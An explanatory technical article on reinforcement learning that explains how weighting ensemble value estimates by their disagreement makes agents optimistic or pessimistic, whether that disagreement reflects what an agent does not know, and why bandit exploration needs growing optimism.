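# Optimistic, pessimistic and neutral agents: weighting value estimates by their disagreement

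## What changes when an agent adds or subtracts the spread of its value estimates?

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step it observes the state of its environment (such as the position in a game or the joint angles of a robot), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The agent tries to learn a policy that earns a lot of reward over the long run, which can mean giving up reward at the next step.

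Many agents compare actions using value estimates, which are predictions of the total reward that will follow from a state, or from an action in a state, given how the agent will behave afterwards. The total is usually discounted, so a reward t steps away counts as γᵗ times its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29. Discounting gives sooner rewards more weight and keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

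The agent can learn after a single step, without waiting for the whole sequence to finish. The value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of whatever comes next, so the agent can use the observed reward plus γ times its own estimate for the next state as a training target. If the reward is 1, the next estimate is 5 and γ is 0.9, the target is 5.5, and the agent moves its old estimate some way towards 5.5. This is efficient but somewhat circular, because the agent trains its estimates on other estimates, so errors pass from one to another.

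A single estimate gives no hint of how well founded it is. An agent can therefore hold several estimates of the same quantity, an ensemble, and look at how far they differ. The members may be separately trained neural networks. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, pointed to a cheaper source. An agent that has learned both a value function and a model of its environment can value a state directly, or simulate one step and value the state where it lands, or simulate two steps, and so on. If the model and the value function were exact, every route would give the same number. Whatever their origin, N estimates Q₁ to Q_N of one action have a mean μ and a disagreement σ, the standard deviation around that mean:

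σ = √( [(Q₁ − μ)² + … + (Q_N − μ)²] / N )

The spread σ is meant to indicate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. How well it does so depends on how the ensemble members are built and trained. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the environment itself, and it remains however much the agent learns. For example, if a bet pays 0 or 10 on a fair coin toss, then after thousands of tosses every member of a well-trained ensemble estimates its value at close to 5. σ is then close to zero, even though each toss still pays either 0 or 10.

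Whether an agent can reduce its ignorance also depends on where its data come from. In online learning, it collects new data, and its actions determine what it can learn next. In offline learning, it has only a fixed dataset. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) illustrates the offline case with a small problem in which each action has a true mean reward, but the agent sees only how often the action occurs in the dataset and its average reward there. An action with two lucky trials can then look better than one with a hundred ordinary trials, and the agent cannot try it again.

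The agent chooses the action with the highest μ + βσ, where the weight β is any real number. Filos and colleagues call the resulting policy seeking when β is positive, averse when it is negative and neutral when it is zero, referring to whether the policy seeks or avoids disagreement among the estimates. The more common names are optimistic, pessimistic and neutral, and they describe only the sign of β.

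Pessimism in this sense is not a dislike of gambling. *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about its own version of the rule, which it applies to the distribution of value estimates. Work on risk-sensitive agents typically uses the distribution of returns (the rewards that actually come in) instead. Once the agent knows the coin bet well, μ + βσ is about 5 at any moderate weight.

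### A choice among three actions

Suppose an agent has four value estimates for each of three actions, A, B and C. The estimates are identical for A, differ a little for B and differ widely for C.

| Action | Estimates | μ | σ | Score at β = −1 | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | **4.00** | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| B | 3, 5, 5, 7 | 5 | 1.41 | 3.59 | **5.00** | 6.41 |
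| C | 0, 4, 4, 8 | 4 | 2.83 | 1.17 | 4.00 | **6.83** |

From the same twelve value estimates, the pessimistic agent picks A, the neutral agent B and the optimistic agent C. B has the highest mean, so the pessimistic and optimistic agents each give up one unit of estimated reward. In return, the pessimistic agent gets an option for which every ensemble member gives the same estimate. The optimistic agent gets a chance that C is worth 8 and, if it is learning online, an observation that helps to determine whether it is.

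To find where the choice switches, treat each score as a straight line in β, with height μ at β = 0 and slope σ. The agent takes whichever line is highest. Two actions tie when μ₁ + βσ₁ = μ₂ + βσ₂, which gives

β = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂ − σ₁)

A and B tie at a weight of (4 − 5) / (1.41 − 0) = −0.71, and B and C tie at (5 − 4) / (2.83 − 1.41) = +0.71. A and C tie at zero, but B scores higher than both there. So the agent picks A at any weight below −0.71, C at any weight above +0.71, and B in between. A mildly pessimistic agent with β = −0.5 therefore makes the same choice as a neutral one.

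The formula does not apply when σ₁ = σ₂, because the lines are then parallel. The gap between the scores is μ₁ − μ₂ at every β, whether the shared σ is 0.1 or 100. An agent that is equally unsure of every action therefore chooses as a neutral agent would, even if it is optimistic or pessimistic. The weight can change the choice only when the estimates disagree more about some actions than others.

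Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both μ and σ by ten and leaves the switching points unchanged, so β does not depend on the units of reward. A fixed β has less effect as the estimates converge. For example, if more data halve the disagreement on B and C without changing the means, the switching points move out to −1.41 and +1.41, and the agents with β = −1 and β = +1 both pick B.

### What the number β leaves open

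A reported weight is hard to interpret without knowing what it multiplies. With two ensemble members, which is very common in practice, the mean μ is halfway between the two estimates and σ is half the distance between them, so μ − σ is the lower estimate and μ + σ is the higher one. For estimates of 3 and 7, μ is 5 and σ is 2, so the two scores are 3 and 7. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) derives this result and uses it to reinterpret older algorithms. An agent that takes the minimum of two estimates is, in effect, applying the rule with β = −1.

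That equivalence depends on dividing by N inside the square root. The sample standard deviation divides by N − 1 instead, which makes it larger by a factor of √2 for two members. The minimum then corresponds to β = −1/√2, or about −0.71, as Tasdighi and colleagues note. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces σ with the average absolute difference between pairs of estimates because that measure is less sensitive to outliers. With this measure, the minimum of two estimates corresponds to a weight of −0.5.

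With more than two members, the identity no longer holds in general. The lowest of the four estimates for C is 0, whereas μ − σ is 1.17. Matching the minimum would take β = −1.41 for C and β = −1.73 for the estimates 0, 8, 8 and 8.

The expected value of σ also depends on the number of ensemble members, even when the underlying spread of the estimates does not change, as Cetin and Celiktutan (2023) pointed out in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*. Their closed formula for this dependence wrongly treats the deviations from the mean as independent, when they must sum to zero, but the dependence is real. If the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the expected σ is 1/√π, about 0.56, with two members and about 0.92 with ten. This happens because σ measures distance from the members' own mean, which is calculated from the members and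 so lies close to them when there are few.

So an engineer who replaces two networks with ten and leaves β at −1 raises the average penalty by nearly two thirds, even though the agent is no less certain. The sample standard deviation narrows this gap, averaging 0.80 for two networks and 0.97 for ten. The average pairwise difference eliminates it, since its expected value in this case is 1.13 for any ensemble of two or more networks.

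An upper confidence bound, in the strict sense, is an estimate raised by a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, chosen so that the true value lies below the bound with a stated probability. A lower confidence bound is lowered in the same way, so that the true value lies above it with a stated probability. Many papers use these names for μ + βσ and μ − βσ, but no choice of β guarantees that these scores bound the true value. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, add a related bonus to the value estimate but avoid calling the result an upper confidence bound because it is not clear that it is a valid one. Action A's four estimates are all 4, so its score is 4 at every β, but the true value could be 9 if all four share the same mistake. No weight can correct for an error on which the whole ensemble agrees.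 A very large weight can also favour an action that no member rates above the alternative, which bears on whether the rule is rational at all.

### Where the weight enters

So far β has affected only the choice among actions. In a working agent, μ + βσ can appear at three points in the learning process, and the same β has a different effect at each.

The most direct place to apply the weight is the choice of action in the environment. Wahab and colleagues add their bonus only here. They start from Double DQN, a standard algorithm for problems with a short list of possible actions, which usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. They replace this rule with one that always takes the action with the highest sum of estimate and bonus. Their bonus is the largest error that any member of a separate ensemble makes in predicting a known random function, rather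 than σ. They leave the training targets for the agent's main value estimates unchanged. A weight applied here affects the estimates only by changing which data the agent collects. If C turns out to be worth 2, the optimistic agent finds out by trying it, and the estimates for C come down.

In offline learning, the agent's choices add nothing to the dataset, so if it overrates an unfamiliar action, no new experience corrects it. *DROP* (2024), a proposal for combining optimistic and pessimistic learning, describes pessimism as particularly useful offline because it keeps the agent among states it knows.

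Agents that control continuous quantities, such as the torque on a robot's joints, cannot list all their actions and compare the scores. Instead, they have a critic, often an ensemble of networks, that estimates values, and an actor, a separate network that proposes actions. Training adjusts the actor so that its proposals score higher with the critic, and that score may be μ + βσ. The weight β therefore has a lasting effect on the policy. For example, a negative β pushes the actor away from regions where the critic's networks disagree, and the actor keeps avoiding them at later steps and usually also after training, when the agent is deployed.

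The last place to apply the weight is the training target, where the agent adds the weighted disagreement to its estimate for the next state before multiplying by γ. In the earlier example, with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, suppose that two critics value the next state at 3 and 7. The neutral target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With β = −1 it is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and with β = +1 it is 7.3. This changes the agent's estimates of what actions are worth, and the change spreads because the new estimates go into the targets for earlier states. If the weight takes 1 off the next estimate at every step, and the disagreement does not shrink, the values eventually fall by 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. With γ = 0.99 they fall by 99. Even if σ is the same for every action, and so would not affect the choice between them, it still lowers or raises every target.

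Existing algorithms combine the three differently. TD3 and SAC, two widely used actor-critic algorithms from 2018, both use the minimum of two critics in their targets to counter overestimation bias, the upward error that arises when an agent picks the highest of several noisy estimates. As Werge and colleagues describe them, SAC also trains its actor on the minimum, whereas TD3 trains its actor on a single critic, which amounts to no systematic weight. OAC, by Ciosek and colleagues, uses a separate weight in each place.

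| Algorithm | Choosing actions while learning | Training the actor | Training targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN with the bonus of Wahab and colleagues | positive bonus | no actor | no bonus |
| TD3 | actor's proposal plus noise | one critic | β = −1 |
| SAC | random draw from the actor | β = −1 | β = −1 |
| OAC | β = +4.66 | β = −3.65 | β = −1 |

An automated search chose the OAC weights for good performance on four simulated robots, so they do not reflect a judgment about how likely the estimates are to be wrong. The weights are large enough to produce scores well outside the range of the critics' predictions. When the two critics predict 3 and 7, OAC guides exploration with a score of 14.3, trains its actor with a score of −2.3, and uses 3 in the target. To limit the effect of this optimism, OAC computes a new exploration policy at every step, separate from the actor, limits how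 far it can depart from the actor, and uses it only to gather data. The high score therefore never enters a training target and affects the critic only through the data the agent collects.

An agent can be optimistic and pessimistic at once, as OAC is, so calling a whole agent one or the other can mislead. Tasdighi and colleagues designed their algorithm around separate settings for the critic's targets and the actor, and Werge and colleagues let the agent learn the two weights during training. In Werge and colleagues' experiments, the weight on the targets soon became negative, while the weight on the actor stayed between neutral and optimistic.

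## Does disagreement among estimates show what the agent does not know?

An agent that weights σ can respond to its own ignorance only if σ is large where the agent lacks data and small where it has plenty. The formula for σ does not ensure this.

### Ensembles of separate networks

A neural network starts with random parameters, and training adjusts them until its outputs fit the data. A large network can fit the same data in many ways, so two networks that start with different parameters give nearly the same outputs at the training points but can give quite different ones elsewhere.

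Random starting parameters alone may produce too little variety. The bootstrap, a statistical method, adds more by giving each member a different random sample of the data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each observed step a 50% chance of entering each member's dataset. If the members use such samples to estimate the value of the earlier coin bet, which pays 0 or 10, their averages after n tosses have a spread of about 5/√n. That is 0.5 after 100 tosses and 0.05 after 10,000. The typical error of an average of n tosses is the same size, so here σ matches the agent's ignorance well.

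Resampling cannot add variety that the data lack. If the agent has never received a reward, every sample contains only zero rewards, and every network may learn to predict zero everywhere. The disagreement σ would then be zero even in states the agent has never visited.

To prevent this, Osband and colleagues add a fixed random prior function to each member. The member's estimate becomes the sum of a trainable network and a second network whose random parameters are frozen. Training adjusts the trainable network so that the sum fits the data. For example, suppose three frozen networks output 2, −1 and 3 in a visited state whose observed value is 0. The trainable networks learn to output −2, 1 and −3, so all three estimates are 0. In an unvisited state, the frozen outputs might be −1, 4 and 2, and the trainable networks have not been trained to cancel them. If the trainable networks output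 0 there, the estimates equal the frozen outputs and σ is about 2.1.

In a simple case this method is exact. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that training on suitably noisy copies of the data, with a random prior and a penalty on large parameters, draws samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that combines prior beliefs with the evidence. For a single unknown number, with prior variance λ and observation noise of variance s², the posterior variance after n observations is

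1 / (n/s² + 1/λ)

If λ and s² are both 4, the standard deviation is 2 before any data, 1 after three observations and 0.2 after 99. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and the choice of prior matters more for them. In *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weng (2023) designs the frozen networks to make the initial value estimates as diverse as possible, instead of leaving their diversity to chance.

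Some other ways of producing many estimates do not measure ignorance. Dropout, for instance, switches off random units in a single network, so repeated runs give different outputs. Osband and colleagues prove that, at a fixed dropout rate, the spread of these outputs is the same whether the dataset contains each observation once or a thousand times.

### An ensemble inside one agent

Filos and colleagues use the term implicit value ensemble for the estimates that an agent gets from one learned model and one value function. Simulating k steps gives the estimate

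v̂ₖ = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r̂ₖ + γᵏv̂(ŝₖ)

where r̂₁ to r̂ₖ are the predicted rewards and v̂(ŝₖ) is the value function's estimate for the state predicted after k steps. Simulating 0, 1, …, n steps gives n + 1 estimates. The following example uses γ = 0.9 and up to two simulated steps.

| Simulated steps | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 |
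| 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05 |
| σ | 0 | 1.32 |

When the simulations involve no chance, a σ above zero means that the model, the value function or both are wrong. But the two can agree on a wrong value. Suppose the familiar state leads to no reward, but the model predicts a reward of 1 at every step and the value function predicts 10. The estimates are still 10, 10 and 10, and σ is zero, although the true value is 0. Filos and colleagues argue that training both parts on real data guards against such consistent errors. Dreamer, one of the agents they used, has less of this protection because its value function learns only from sequences that the model simulates. Training therefore pulls the two towards agreement even where the model is wrong.

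The members share all their parameters, so they might not differ away from the data. Filos and colleagues tested this on a problem with a one-dimensional state. They trained eleven estimates, from simulations of 0 to 10 steps, towards the same ten values. Afterwards σ was zero at and around the training points and above zero elsewhere, even though the estimates differed only in how they combined the same networks. In Muesli, another agent in their experiments, the members also have different training targets, because the target for each simulated step comes from a different point in the recorded experience.

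### Tests on unfamiliar states and levels

Filos and colleagues first tested the signal in a 5×5 grid. They recorded 500 steps of random movement from the bottom-right corner and removed every step into or out of the top-left cell. The agent then learned a model and a value function from the remaining data. The disagreement, σ, was higher at the top-left cell than at the visited ones. As the number of simulated steps rose from 1 to 20, the disagreement spread to other cells, and its pattern came to resemble that of an ensemble of separately trained value functions.

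This was an easy case. The agent stored its values and model in tables, so the entries for the missing cell kept their random initial values. The reward was zero everywhere, so σ only had to separate learned zeros from those random values. The comparison comes from a single run.

Filos and colleagues ran a harder test on five games from Procgen, a suite that generates levels automatically, so that an agent can train on some levels and face new ones. They trained Muesli agents from screen images for 100 million frames each, varied the number of training levels, and measured σ over five simulated steps. σ was low on the training levels, however many there were, and higher on unseen levels. With more training levels, σ on the unseen levels fell and the agents' scores there improved.

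The researchers had helped the agents in this test by adding fixed random priors to the parts of the model that predict rewards and values, so the result does not show how well the signal works in an unmodified agent. An explicit ensemble of five value outputs behaved similarly, though in only one training run. Both comparisons use averages over whole groups of levels, so they show that σ rises with unfamiliarity but not whether it is informative about individual actions. An agent choosing between two actions in the same state needs σ to be informative about each of them.

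### Too little disagreement between clusters of data

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that σ can be far too small in the gaps between familiar regions. They generated a smooth random function from 0 to 10 and sampled it in three tight clusters of 50 points each. The ten networks in a bootstrapped ensemble disagreed little in the gaps between clusters, although their predictions there were inaccurate. Adding ordinary random networks as priors did not solve the problem.

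This happens because each prior is a randomly initialised network of the usual kind, which is close to a straight line over this interval. If the trainable part also learns something close to a straight line, cancelling the prior at x = 2 and x = 8 cancels it at x = 5 too, where there is no data.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore build their priors from random waves. Each prior is a sum of m cosines,

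g(x) = √(2/m) × [cos(ω₁x + b₁) + … + cos(ωₘx + bₘ)]

with random frequencies ω and random shifts b. A length scale ℓ sets how quickly the prior varies. With many cosines, the correlation between the prior's values at two points a distance d apart is about exp(−d²/2ℓ²), which is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ. Cancelling the prior at one point therefore reveals almost nothing about its value three length scales away, and the estimates continue to differ there.

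They use these priors in epistemic neural networks, which take a random index as an extra input and give a different prediction for each index. The spread of these predictions serves as σ. With ten possible indices, such a network is in effect an ensemble of ten members, each with its own prior.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared methods on the synthetic task and eight public regression datasets. They sorted each public dataset by one input variable, held out the middle third as unfamiliar, and repeated this for ten splits. The detection score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar point has a higher σ than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It counts only unfamiliar points with larger prediction errors than 90% of the familiar ones. The other measure is the correlation between σ and the size of the error.

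| Method | Detection, eight datasets | Correlation with error, eight datasets | Detection, synthetic task | Correlation with error, synthetic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.931 | 0.410 |
| Ordinary network priors | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.995 | 0.393 |
| Fourier (random wave) priors, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.997 | 0.596 |
| Fourier (random wave) priors, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.997 | 0.681 |

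Fourier priors are clearly better at flagging unfamiliar points overall, but not on every dataset. On Power the score rises from 0.557 for the bootstrapped ensemble to 0.907 with ℓ = 0.25, while on Energy it falls from 0.896 to 0.847. On the public datasets, disagreement has the highest average correlation with error in the plain bootstrapped ensemble. This may be because its members learn from the observed outcomes and can disagree more where these are hard to predict. In the versions with priors, a separate network makes the prediction, and σ depends only on which inputs appeared in training. The correlations are approximate because the researchers measured error against a network trained on the full dataset, not known true values.

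Even the best average correlation is weak, since a correlation of 0.3 means that σ accounts for about 9% of the variation in error. The detection score depends only on the ranking of σ, not its size. On the synthetic task, ordinary priors score 0.995 even though their σ is far too small between the clusters. The size matters for the rule μ + βσ because a σ that is ten times too small has the same effect as a β that is ten times too small.

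### Passing uncertainty back through the training targets

The regression tests involve a single prediction, but the value of an action also depends on what follows. In the earlier example, two critics value the next state at 3 and 7, the reward is 1 and γ = 0.9. If each critic trains on its own estimate, their targets are 3.7 and 7.3, so the disagreement of 2 at the next state correctly becomes 1.8 one step earlier. If both critics train on the lower estimate, as in TD3 and SAC, they share the target 3.7, and a good fit leaves no disagreement about the action even though the critics still disagree about the state it leads to.

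Osband and colleagues identified the same problem in methods that represent each value as a probability distribution. If such a method treats the current and next values as independent and minimises their average squared difference, the best fit for the current value has zero variance, however uncertain the next value is. Training each ensemble member on its own target avoids this.

With random priors, however, separate targets create a difficulty of their own. Let f be a member's trainable network and g its prior. The member trains f(s) + g(s) towards r + γ[f(s′) + g(s′)], where s is the current state, s′ is the next one and r is the reward. Moving the priors to one side shows what the trainable network has to learn:

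f(s) is trained towards [r + γg(s′) − g(s)] + γf(s′)

The expression in the first pair of brackets acts as an altered reward. Suppose the true reward is 0. A member whose prior is 2 at s and −1 at s′ learns from a reward of −2.9, while a member with priors of −1 and 3 learns from a reward of 3.7. Perfect training would cancel these alterations over a whole sequence of visited states. Real networks fit them imperfectly, and the errors pass from one target to the next. Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe this as the prior leaking into the reward signal.

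Their solution separates three jobs that ordinary training combines. A base network learns values from the rewards alone. A corrector learns to cancel the prior at visited states and actions, which leaves a residue only where data are missing. A third network predicts the discounted sum of future residues. With a discount factor of 0.9, if a member's only future residue is 2 and occurs two steps ahead, this network adds 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 to that member's current estimate. The combined loss, which they call temporal uncertainty difference learning, trains each network towards its own target, so an error in one job cannot hide an error in another.

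To test it, they froze a partly trained policy for swinging up a pole on a simulated cart and trained only the value estimates. Ordinary training gave almost the same σ in frequently visited and rarely visited states. With the separate losses, σ was low in frequently visited states and higher in rarely visited ones, and followed the size of the errors more closely. On a simulated running robot, both measures improved only for length scales of 2.5 or more. On the cart, the value estimates remained poor in parts of the rarely visited regions, and the true value could lie well outside μ ± σ.

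With this design, σ no longer depends on rewards. An action with erratic rewards and one with steady rewards have the same σ if the corrector has learned both equally well. σ is also measured in the units of the random prior, so the weight β no longer adjusts automatically to the scale of rewards. Diaz-Bone and colleagues compensate by dividing the base values by a running measure of their range. Their full algorithm, DEVOTE, passes on the absolute size of the residues, so its bonus is an average magnitude instead of a standard deviation.

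Wahab and colleagues also use known random functions, but they directly measure the error in predicting them. A predictor trained to copy a random function f would learn too fast for their purpose, because its error would concern only the current action and not the states that follow. They therefore define an artificial reward, f(s, a) − γf(s′, a′), for which f is the correct value function. If f is 4 now and 2 at the next step, the artificial reward with γ = 0.9 is 2.2, and adding the discounted next value of 1.8 gives 4 again. The predictors learn from these rewards step by step, as the agent's main value estimates do, so their errors should shrink at a similar pace. Because f is known, the agent can detect an error that all the predictors share. The method still assumes that errors about f indicate errors about the real task.

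### Networks that stop adapting

σ has to keep changing as the agent learns. Once the agent has explored one region, the disagreement there should fall, and uncertainty about more distant regions should start to guide it. Neural networks can gradually lose the ability to make such changes, a problem known as loss of plasticity.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues studied this in a U-shaped maze without rewards. They tracked dormant neurons, whose average activity is at most 5% of the average in their layer. Without intervention, the fraction of dormant neurons grew during training, and the agent eventually stopped reaching new parts of the maze. They countered this with soft resets, which move a network's parameters part of the way towards fresh random values at regular intervals. Stronger resets improved coverage of the maze.

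The experiment does not show how much of the failure came from σ itself, because the researchers reset both the network that passes on uncertainty and the actor that follows it, and they counted dormant neurons in the actor. Moderate resets could bring the fraction of dormant neurons close to zero while the agent still explored too little, so dormancy cannot be the whole explanation.

### Ensembles whose members grow alike

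Ensemble members may also become similar during training. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, trained two networks to fit a sine wave. The networks differed in size, starting parameters, batch size and learning rate, but the similarity of their outputs rose from 0% to 98% on a standard measure for comparing networks.

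Training should produce some of this similarity, since both networks were learning the same curve. It becomes a problem if the networks also extrapolate the same way and make the same mistakes where they have no data. The similarity measure cannot show whether they do. Its linear form, which Sheikh and Bölöni used for their reinforcement learning agent, ignores scale, so outputs of 1, 2 and 3 count as identical to outputs of 10, 20 and 30.

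For that agent, they used an algorithm that builds its training target from the lowest of several estimates. In the game Catcher, a version with two networks scored higher at the two checkpoints where the networks were less alike than at the two where they were more alike. Four checkpoints from one training run cannot show whether the similarity affected the scores or the reverse. They got more persuasive evidence by adding to the training loss a term that rewards differences in the overall size of the networks' parameters. With the best version of this term for each game, scores at least doubled in Pixelcopter and rose by at least half in Asterix.

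These performance gains do not establish that σ became a better measure of what the agent does not know, because pushing networks apart can increase disagreement in familiar states as well as unfamiliar ones. A useful ensemble needs diversity where data are missing, and random priors are meant to provide it.

### When disagreement includes luck

σ can also be too large, because it picks up aleatoric uncertainty. Whether this happens depends on what each estimate represents. In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent predicts the whole range of returns instead of their average. Osband and colleagues point out that for a coin, such a prediction keeps its weight on heads and tails as the tosses accumulate. For the coin bet, the spread of the predicted returns therefore remains 5 forever. An optimistic agent that used this spread as σ would keep returning to the bet with nothing left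 to learn about its average.

Luck can also make ensemble members disagree when they estimate average values, if they never stop reacting to individual outcomes. Suppose each member sees its own tosses and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards every new payout. The estimates then keep fluctuating around 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.15, whether the members have seen a hundred tosses or a million. Making the adjustments smaller over time, or averaging over more data, reduces these fluctuations.

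In an implicit ensemble, chance in the simulations can make the estimates disagree. If the model draws a random outcome for the bet, a one-step simulation gives 0 or 10 while the value function gives 5, so σ is 2.5 even though both the model and the value function are correct. Filos and colleagues largely avoid this by using models such as Muesli's, which predict expected rewards and values instead of drawing random outcomes. The agent's choice of actions can still vary between simulations, but in the Procgen tests, averaging over 100 action sequences instead of one changed σ only slightly.

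## How much optimism does an agent need to keep learning?

The simplest setting for this question is the two-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, unknown to the agent, and 0 otherwise. There are no states to move through, so an arm's value is its average reward. Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best arm. If the arms' average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.1 to the regret.

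If the agent overrates an arm, it chooses that arm and the payouts bring the estimate down, but if it underrates an arm, it chooses the other one and gets no data that could bring the estimate up. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, describe how optimism exploits this difference: if an optimistic agent's choice turns out poor, its estimate must have been too high, and the agent learns from the experience.

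### An unlucky start

Suppose the worse arm has paid 50 times in 100 tries, which matches its true average of 0.5. The better arm has a true average of 0.6 but has paid only once in four tries, for an average of 0.25. A start this bad or worse happens about 18% of the time.

The agent scores each arm by its average reward plus a bonus of √(η/n), where n is the number of times it has tried that arm and η sets the size of the bonus. A pessimistic agent subtracts the same amount. The last row of the table uses UCB1, an algorithm whose bonus also depends on the total number of tries so far, here 104.

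| Rule | Worse arm, 100 tries | Better arm, 4 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Average − √(1/n) | **0.40** | −0.25 |
| Average | **0.50** | 0.25 |
| Average + √(0.1/n) | **0.53** | 0.41 |
| Average + √(1/n) | 0.60 | **0.75** |
| UCB1 | 0.80 | **1.77** |

These bonuses translate roughly into the weight β. For an arm that pays about half the time, the average of n payouts has a standard error of 0.5/√n. If σ matches this error, a bonus of √(η/n) corresponds to β = 2√η. This gives a β of 0.63 for the mild optimist in the third row, 2 for the stronger one and about 6 for UCB1.

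The pessimistic, neutral and mildly optimistic agents all choose the worse arm. That arm's average stays near 0.5, and the better arm's score does not change because the agents never try it. The mildly optimistic agent would return to the better arm only if the worse arm's average fell below about 0.41, which has less than a one in a thousand chance of ever happening. Over the next 10,000 choices, an agent stuck on the worse arm loses about 1,000 units of reward.

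The bonus √(1/n) is enough to send the agent back to the better arm here, but a few more losses can change that. Suppose the better arm loses every time the agent tries it, while the worse arm's average stays at 0.5. After two more losses, the better arm scores 0.575 and the agent switches to the worse one. The worse arm's bonus shrinks with use, and the agent returns to the better arm once it has tried the worse one 179 times. After a third loss, it returns only after about 2,300 tries of the worse arm. After a fourth, the better arm scores 0.479. The worse arm's score never falls that low, so the agent does not return. The probability of four such losses is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%.

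### A bonus that grows while an arm is neglected

UCB1 avoids this kind of permanent lock-in. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, define its score as

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of choices so far and ln is the natural logarithm. While the agent neglects an arm, n stays fixed and t keeps growing, so the bonus rises without limit. An arm with four tries has a bonus of 1.52 at t = 104 and 2.15 at t = 10,000. The agent therefore returns to every arm eventually, at longer and longer intervals.

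The factor 2 ln t comes from a standard bound on how far an average of n rewards between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true value. The chance that the average is too low by √(2 ln t / n) or more is at most 1/t⁴, and so is the chance that it is too high by that much. For UCB1 to choose the worse arm, at least one of three things must be true: the better arm's average is too low by more than its bonus, the worse arm's average is too high by more than its bonus, or the worse arm's bonus is still more than half the gap Δ between the true averages. The first two are so unlikely that they add only a small constant to the expected number of mistakes. The third is impossible once the agent has tried the worse arm 8 ln T / Δ² times, where T is the total number of choices it will make.

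Each mistake costs Δ, so for two arms the expected regret is at most

8 ln T / Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ

With Δ = 0.1, the bound is about 737 after 10,000 choices and 1,106 after a million. An agent that always chooses the worse arm loses 1,000 and 100,000 respectively. The guarantee is therefore very valuable over the longer run but of little use over the shorter one, where such an agent loses not much more than the bound.

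No algorithm that does well on every problem of this kind can achieve slower than logarithmic growth in mistakes, a result that Auer and colleagues credit to Lai and Robbins (1985). The constant can be much smaller than the one in UCB1's bound, though. In this example, the lower limit on the number of mistakes grows as about 49 ln T, whereas the bound for UCB1 grows as 800 ln T.

A smaller bonus also worked better in practice. Auer and colleagues tried a version of UCB1 that uses the measured variance of the rewards and has a bonus at most about a third as large. It beat UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. In the lock-in example it scores the arms at 0.61 and 0.79, so it also goes back to the better one.

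An agent can also keep collecting data without optimism by choosing a random arm some of the time and the arm with the highest average otherwise. If it chooses randomly 10% of the time, it still picks the worse of two arms 5% of the time after it has learned which is better, so its regret grows in proportion to T. If the rate of random choices falls as 1/t, the regret grows only logarithmically, but the proof requires the designer to know a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the next one. When Auer and colleagues tuned this method for each of their seven test problems, it did best on most of them, but its performance usually fell quickly when it was poorly tuned.

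### Why a fixed amount of optimism is not enough

UCB1's bonus corresponds to η = 2 ln t, which keeps growing. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens when η stays fixed. In their model, customers take turns choosing one of two products, and each sees all earlier ratings. A customer may value a product at anything within √(η/n) of its average rating, so the model covers optimists, pessimists, neutral customers and mixtures of them. The same mathematics describes a single agent that makes all the choices.

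They prove that, with probability at least e^(−O(η)), no customer chooses the better product after the initial ratings. Here O(η) stands for some constant times η, and the full bound also depends on the gap between the products and the number of initial ratings. This bound falls quickly as η rises, but it does not depend on the number of customers, so the expected regret grows in proportion to that number.

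In the proof, the better product's initial ratings happen to be low, and the worse product's average never drops below a somewhat higher level. If the gap between the two levels is more than twice the initial margin √(η/n), no score within the permitted range can put the better product first. Even with endless customers, the worse product's average has a nonzero chance of never dropping below that level, because the level is below the product's true value and the average settles down as ratings accumulate.

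The theorem requires average rewards that are not too close to 0 or 1 and a minimum number of initial ratings, which grows with η. With less initial data, as in the lock-in example, Banihashem and colleagues have a similar result in which a limited number of customers may try the better product before everyone abandons it.

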